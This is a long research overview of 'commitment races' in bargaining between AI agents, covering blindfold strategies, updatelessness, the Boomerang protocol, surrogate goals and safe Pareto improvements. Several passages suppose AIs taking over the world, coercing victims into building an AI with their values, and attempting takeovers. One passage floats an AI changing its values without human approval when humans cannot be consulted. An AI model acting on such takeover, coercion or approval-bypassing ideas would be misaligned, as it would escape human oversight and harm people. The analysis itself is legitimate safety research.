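An agent can also avoid giving in by not finding out what others have committed to. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested wearing a blindfold in Chicken. Throwing out the steering wheel is pointless if the other driver can't see it, so two blindfolded drivers would both keep theirs. A scanner that beeps when the other car swerves would help them avoid crashes.

Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold, so adding a scanner does not end the race. The commenter answered that leaving out the scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it, and that in acausal bargaining either side can decline to simulate the other. Kokotajlo pointed out that the other side can still simulate you. Declining to simulate them is then itself a commitment to act on your existing beliefs, in the hope that they will notice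 and adapt.

Blindfolds don't remove the risk of a crash either. With the earlier payoffs, blindfolded drivers who each drive straight 10% of the time still crash in one game out of a hundred. This is the same crash rate as for the drivers who had to decide whether to throw out their steering wheels without seeing each other's choice.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposes a general solution for artificial superintelligences (ASIs), which is to commit before reading anyone else's commitments. The author argues that this leaves agents plenty of time, because they can put off reading while they think. The only other deadline arises if an agent uses so much computing power on its decision that others can no longer simulate it. In thought experiments, very simple agents, such as rocks with ultimatums painted on them, win by committing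 immediately. The author replies that agents this simple are, in reality, either powerless or the creations of cleverer agents, who are then the actual bargaining partners.

Commitments made blind may still clash, so the post proposes limited punishments. In its main example, two agents are dividing a pie and each has committed to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each and cut each other to 49%. Both are now two points short, so each destroys another point, which leaves them with 48%. The cuts keep shrinking until each share x satisfies x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), which gives x = 47. Together, the agents lose 6% of the pie.

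The additional punishment discourages agents from gambling on greedy demands. If agents only cut each other's share to 49%, one of them could safely demand 70%. It would get 70% from anyone who asked for just 30%, and it would still keep 49% against a tougher opponent.

The losses grow quickly as demands rise. If both agents demand (50 + e)% under the same punishment rule, each ends up with (50 − 3e)%. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two thirds, neither gets anything. The author expects superintelligences to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this. Kokotajlo's two AIs, whose demands overlapped by 4.9 points, would keep about 57% and 28% of their resource, which is much better than war.

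On 13 April the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The doubt was that agents might accidentally imagine each other accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later, the author found a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an agent makes one exception to its commitment: it yields to any rock that became a rock without knowing about the exception. The agent does better when it meets such rocks, and the exception can't encourage anyone to become one, because it excludes everyone who knew about it. But if other agents make this exception, an agent benefits from becoming a rock as long as it doesn't know about the exception when it does so. The race may then return, with ignorance again an advantage, as in Kokotajlo's original argument.

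A commenter had suggested solving the problem by refusing a rock's offer, because refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, and because everyone will learn to distrust rocks if many turn out to be former greedy agents. The author thought this might be right, but was now less certain that races end fairly. The pie scheme might still stop a small overlap from escalating.

Samin's readers raised a similar problem. Any sensible driver swerves to avoid a boulder, so agents have a reason to pretend to be boulders. Samin would swerve for natural boulders but not for ones that someone created to influence him. Telling them apart requires knowing where an agent came from, which may be as hard as the verification problems Leskelä describes.

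### Why updatelessness does not settle the matter

Some people expect superintelligences to avoid races by being updateless, meaning they would stick to the policy that looked best from their earlier beliefs. Soto argued against this in 2024, starting with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth $450 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent has no reason to pay, but an updateless agent pays anyway.

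The updateless agent benefits because its decision doesn't depend on how the coin landed. But agents usually need their decisions to depend on what they learn, and Soto argues that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs can tell it when to let them. The same choice arises in Chicken, where a driver who waits to see what the other driver does can be exploited, but a driver who ignores the other may crash. Even thinking about the other driver is a way of learning about them, so an updateless agent that starts out expecting the other to yield may commit after very little thought, and if both drivers do this, they will crash.

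An agent could try to learn everything first and then decide which information to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit the dependence. Otherwise, the agent is being updateless again.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant, because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that what the past self would have wanted depends on its beliefs, and that agents with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies. He also doubted that greater intelligence alone would solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating copies of itself. Smarter agents may likewise find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more for themselves.

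DiGiovanni thinks updatelessness could prevent some accidents. If an agent acts as a wiser version of its past self would have wanted, it won't go to war merely because it hadn't considered another standard of fairness, which may be what happened to Kokotajlo's two AIs. But if two agents both refuse to let the other's demands influence them, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves.

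Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and also coordinate easily from the start. This estimate covers several claims at once, so it is only weak evidence of how likely races are. It is also unclear whether updateless agents or more adaptable ones would last longer. Updateless agents bet heavily on their early beliefs and could ruin themselves in conflicts, while more adaptable agents could lose their resources to bullies.

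### Defences that agents already have

In a later reply to Dai, Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic, though he still considered commitment races one of his top priorities. He suspected that no simple decision theory does well among many agents that can learn about each other and modify themselves, and that most humans might outperform the best one. He therefore proposed looking at other designs, such as an agent that maximises expected utility but rejects any option that a built-in classifier flags as exploitation. How well this works depends on whether adversaries can find forms of exploitation that the classifier misses.

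Kokotajlo also argued that real agents don't begin as consequentialists in his narrow sense unless someone builds them that way. Evolution, culture or learning will probably have given them defences against exploitation, such as ideas of fairness that people with different interests can share. Agents that understand commitment races also have a reason to avoid becoming consequentialists. Bullying becomes less worthwhile as more agents have such defences, because bullies waste resources, get into fights and may cause others to gang up on them.

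DiGiovanni replied that exploiters might adopt equally rigid rules against compromise. Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, but agreed that others may still do terrible things to it. If enough others have already committed to this, resisting could leave the agent worse off than giving in.

Dai doubted that humans are an encouraging example. Many people give in to empty threats, such as the threat of hell, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AIs that learn from humans or defer to them might do no better, and future threats may be unlike anything human instincts evolved to handle.

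Kokotajlo replied that society mostly functions anyway. Most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem, because governments suppress it. He thought that if AIs took over the world, they would most likely squabble, perhaps fight a little, and then establish norms and a stable government. But the kidnapping example relies on an existing government, and Leskelä's multipolar scenarios have no authority strong enough to do what that government does. Dai added that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content. A superintelligence could instead demand that its victims build an AI with its values and let that AI take over.

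Kokotajlo expected AIs to be much better than humans at avoiding such conflicts by default, but conceded that AIs that defer to humans would be only about as good at it as those humans. He thought much of the risk of a really nasty conflict came from this, and perhaps even more from the possibility that people would build naive consequentialists, knowingly or not.

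## Conditional and delayed commitments, and ways to limit the damage

If some AIs will race anyway, the outcome depends a lot on the kind of commitments they make. Several proposals try to make commitments more flexible, slower to take effect or less destructive when they clash, without removing the incentive to commit.

### Committing to a procedure

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that an agent could commit early to a procedure and settle the facts later. When it met a bargaining partner, the two would use some protocol to agree on a model of the world, then apply a bargaining solution such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. This is a conditional commitment, meaning that its content depends on what others do or have committed to.

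The commenter admitted that agents would still have to choose which solutions to accept, and Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war over that choice. Kokotajlo thought the idea might be reasonable, but asked what would happen with agents that were otherwise cooperative but didn't want to agree on a world model. He also felt "burned" by earlier commitments that had looked good but turned out to be dangerous. The commenter suggested adding a "deliberation module", which would let the agent drop the protocol if the other side gave convincing reasons. Kokotajlo liked this, provided the module reasoned about universal principles and natural meeting points rather than which choice had the best expected outcome, because otherwise a threat would count as a convincing reason.

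Another commenter proposed attaching exceptions to every commitment, such as "unless I find an agent with commitment X". Kokotajlo replied that a conditional commitment is still a commitment, and somebody has to choose the conditions. Finding the right exceptions may take a long time. While looking for them, an agent may realise that some rival will threaten it whatever it does and, if it is a coward, it will make an exception for that rival. Agents therefore have a reason to fix their exceptions early, which recreates the commitment race.

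The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar difficulty in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before they discover the clash. Each could instead make an exception for when it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But if others can see that an agent will back down, they have a reason to make high demands of it, so each AI may prefer to leave out the exception.

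Suppose a clash leaves both agents with nothing, and an agent that backs down gets 40%. Holding out for 60% then gives a larger expected share if the other agent is more than two-thirds likely to back down. An exception that others can easily verify raises that probability to nearly 100%.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, both employers get nothing. Each assistant submits a program that can read the other's. Suppose each expects the other's program to pick the slot that the other's employer prefers, but to switch if it meets a program that never does. Each assistant then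 does best by submitting a program that always picks its own employer's favourite slot. If both do this, both have guessed wrong and the meeting doesn't happen, although either could have submitted a more flexible program.

Conditional commitments are also harder to verify than unconditional ones, such as removing the steering wheel in a game of chicken. The other side has to know how the agent would respond to commitments that nobody has made yet and, if the agent has a deliberation module, which arguments would convince it.

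### The Boomerang protocol

The Boomerang protocol, developed under Clifton's mentorship, gives agents time to notice a clash before their commitments bind. The agents publish them on a shared system, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body, which enforces four rules.

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period after publication. Nobody can shorten the period, because agents would then race to end it.
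2. The agent can still revert its commitment. Before the period ends, it submits its final decision as a hash, a scrambled code that others can't read but can later check against the original. It reveals the decision after the period ends. Anyone who learns the decision earlier can cancel the commitment, so the agent has a reason to keep it secret.
3. An agent can make its final decision depend on another agent's only if its own tentative period ends later.
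4. An agent can allow an earlier committer to depend on its own later decision, but the earlier committer can decline.

The protocol's author illustrates the rules with a version of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 100. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gains 10, and the one who swerves hits a shrubbery and loses 20. The tentative period lasts a minute. One second into the game, Alice commits to daring. Bob doesn't see this in time and makes the same commitment a second later.

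In ordinary Chicken they would now crash. Here Bob submits the hashed decision to revert if Alice doesn't, and Alice submits the decision not to revert. Once both have revealed their decisions, Alice's commitment binds and Bob's lapses, so she gets 10 and he gets −20.

Bob would gain nothing by deciding to dare unconditionally, because Alice can't see his decision in time to be deterred by it. With a conditional decision, he reverts if Alice keeps her commitment, which leaves him 80 better off than daring, and he can still dare if she drops it. But Alice has to trust that he sees this. If she reverts, Bob dares and she gets −20, so keeping her commitment is worthwhile only if she thinks there is at least a 73% chance that his decision is conditional.

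The fourth rule lets Alice and Bob improve on a result that neither had thought about for more than a second or two. Thirty-seven seconds into the game, Bob tentatively commits to a new plan in which both stop, and he declares Alice the more daring driver and pays her 1. He allows her final decision to depend on whether he goes through with this, even though his new commitment freezes after hers. She agrees to revert if he does, and they end up with 11 and −1. Alice could have held out for a better offer, but time might then have run out without a deal. The author suggests a deadline for new offers, followed by a short wait before anyone can refuse the last one.

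Drivers still race to commit first under Boomerang, but the protocol aims to confine that race to the very beginning and to have the loser swerve instead of crash. One critic objected that Alice would rather make an irrevocable commitment somewhere else. The reply was that she loses nothing by using the protocol, since her commitment freezes before Bob's. That reassures only a driver who expects to be first, and one who expects to be second may still prefer to commit elsewhere.

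The protocol therefore needs a system that almost everyone uses, and where commitments are easier to make or more credible than outside it. Its author considers this the hardest part, and suggests starting with a few of the most important agents, who could later penalise anyone committing by other means. Agreement would be easier to reach early, before anyone knows that they could gain more from ruthless commitments.

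An agent could also cheat by announcing its decision publicly and paying a proxy to hash and submit it. Nobody else can prove what the proxy submitted, so nobody can cancel the commitment, but others will believe the announcement if the proxy has a record of reliability. The commitment then becomes credible before the tentative period ends, which the second rule was meant to prevent. Ruthless agents might also dare unconditionally to build a reputation. Making everyone anonymous would stop this, but it would also destroy good reputations.

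Agents can use Boomerang without understanding each other's minds, but they must verify who published first, check that each revealed decision matches its hash, and trust the system to enforce the result. A blockchain can enforce a payment more easily than a physical action such as stopping a car. The order of publication may also be insecure. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, a 2023 paper, points out that such systems already coordinate algorithms with up to billions of dollars at stake, but illustrates their weaknesses with "maximal extractable value", the profit available to whoever controls which transactions go through and in what order. Someone with that control could sell the right to publish first under Boomerang.

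### Making conflict less costly

Another approach keeps the agents' demands the same but changes what happens when they clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Agents can use one without agreeing on what is fair, so Kokotajlo's two AIs could have done so.

The idea began with surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work at the center in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post in 2017. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a formal account of the more general idea in 2022.

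An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something extra, so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. For example, an AI that protects a city might build a successor that also cares about a monument on an empty planet. Suppose the successor gives in to 70% of threats of either kind. The threatener gains 20 from a concession, and loses 10 by carrying out a refused threat against the city or 9 by carrying out one against the monument. Threatening the city is then worth 11 on average (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10), and threatening the monument is worth 11.3 (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 9). The threatener therefore chooses the monument, and the city survives even if the successor refuses.

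The successor must give in to both kinds of threat about equally often. If it gave in less often over the monument, the threatener would go back to threatening the city, and if it gave in more often, it would attract more threats. The threatener has to be able to verify this, which is the problem of believing in a delegate's incentives that Leskelä described. The Center hopes it would be enough to check that a developer has modified the successor's goals and handed the bargaining over to it completely.

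Agents can also replace a war with a simulated one. They bargain as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they honour the result of the simulation. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest a lottery that gives a disputed territory to one side with a probability equal to its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, A would win the war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 30 by fighting. War is then worth 30 to A and 10 to B on average, while the lottery is worth 60 and 40. Both sides must be able to check that the odds reflect their real strength and that the loser will hand over the territory without fighting.

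Renegotiation programs build the same idea into a conditional commitment. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over which values to give a successor. A demands 50% of the influence over those values. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Their demands are incompatible, so B triggers the device.

If both AIs used renegotiation programs, they would make the same demands as before. But if the demands clashed and each AI saw that the other was also using a renegotiation program, each would propose that they both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, they would fight over control instead of destroying everything. Against an opponent that didn't renegotiate, each AI would behave exactly as it would have originally, so neither becomes easier to exploit.

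For this to work, A must be able to verify both that B demands 80% and that B would have demanded the same 80% if A had not been willing to renegotiate. Otherwise B might be demanding more because it expects A to accept a softer fallback.

### When agents would accept an improvement

An agent may refuse an improvement that would benefit everyone because it fears weakening its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, agents that maximise expected utility would always prefer some renegotiation program to one that doesn't renegotiate. The proof holds even if the agents have mistaken beliefs about each other and haven't reached an equilibrium.

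They also proved that each agent expects to do at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate up to a certain minimum. This minimum is the lowest payoff each agent could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, it is 1 for each employer, the payoff both get from slot 3. In the Chicken game used earlier, where each driver gets −10 from a crash, it is −1, the payoff for swerving while the other dares.

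The minimum is low so that it doesn't encourage drivers to dare. If drivers who clashed could fall back on both swerving, for a payoff of 0, someone who would otherwise have swerved and lost 1 might dare instead, so the other driver might refuse to offer that fallback. A fallback worth −1 avoids the problem because clashing is then no better than giving way. The drivers could get −1 each on average by using a lottery in which they crash one time in ten and otherwise both swerve.

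The guarantee can be weak. When agents are dividing a resource, the lowest efficient payoff is nothing, because one efficient outcome gives everything to the other side. If both demand 60% and a clash only destroys the resource, the guarantee leaves them no better off. It helps if a clash would be worse than losing the resource, as with the doomsday device. DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that agents can fail to improve on the minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly. The graded punishments in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* would leave agents who both demand 60% with part of the resource, but there is no similar proof that agents would adopt them.

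The proofs assume that agents submit their programs simultaneously and can read each other's code exactly. They also assume that agents prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff, and are certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Simultaneous submission matters most for commitment races, where agents try to influence each other by committing first. The Center says its unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous submission, but it still has to check.

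The assumption about punishment is plausible if agents examine each other closely. An agent that demands more from those willing to renegotiate would lose their offer of a softer fallback. But an agent that only checks whether its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements might treat their use as a sign of weakness and demand more. The Center has also found that one of the paper's algorithms offers its fallback unconditionally, which encourages others to bargain harder. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but the Center hasn't confirmed it formally.

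Agents may also want different improvements. If one proposes a lottery and the other a limited war, they have a new bargaining problem. The minimum partly solves this, because agents can offer a set of acceptable fallbacks without first agreeing on a favourite.

A harder problem is that making conflict less damaging may make agents greedier, much as insurance can make people careless. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its opponent agrees to limit the damage, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent would refuse. The prospect of a milder conflict has raised its demand, even though the demand doesn't punish the opponent for agreeing. If the opponent then refuses, the two are more likely to end up in a real conflict. Researchers disagree about whether agents would need to rule out such increases before others agreed to take part. It would also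 be difficult to verify what an agent would have demanded if it had held different beliefs years earlier.

### What to commit to early

The Center expects that AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers will lose the option by accident. An AI might hastily make a crude commitment that leaves no room for renegotiation. Developers might also adopt a seemingly prudent rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.

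An agent may need to adopt surrogate goals before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about the threats its demands might provoke, so it has a reason to keep those demands moderate. Someone who sets the demands first, knowing that any threats will later target a surrogate, has less reason for restraint. Delaying a surrogate goal could therefore be a mistake, even though waiting to commit is usually safer in a race. The Center plans to test whether AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, and to urge developers to keep the option open where this takes little effort.

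In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, DiGiovanni suggested leaving most questions about bargaining strategy to smarter AIs, and making sure that something like safe Pareto improvements was in place before it was too late. Kokotajlo agreed, and added that the AIs could also postpone these questions by not thinking about which demands their rivals might make until they had worked out a good way to bargain.

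DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how such a delay might work. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each eventually commit to one program that will bargain for them. Until each knows the other's program, they can prepare, make partial commitments, or open and close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments. A partial commitment restricts the final program without fixing it. For example, Alice could hand her remaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, or put a strong norm of impartiality into a document that governs her behaviour and that others can audit. Bob would need to verify only that restriction for now, and Alice could keep thinking about the rest.

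She might close her channel if she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is bound to it. This is like wearing the blindfold in Chicken, but only until she is ready to commit. If Bob can verify that the channel is closed, he has less reason to lock in a high demand in the meantime, but he might close his own channel for the same reason.

The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible. DiGiovanni doesn't expect this assumption to make much difference to the most promising remedies, but most of them require one AI to check what another would have done, so Leskelä's doubts about opaque minds apply to them. The model also leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time.

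A revised version of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* adds that a program could respond to whether the other agent had checked it before committing. Alice's program might offer Bob better terms if he had looked at it before he committed. Agents in a commitment race usually have an incentive to commit without looking, but Bob would have a reason to look first if he already expected such an offer. Without that expectation, the offer would not give him a reason to look.
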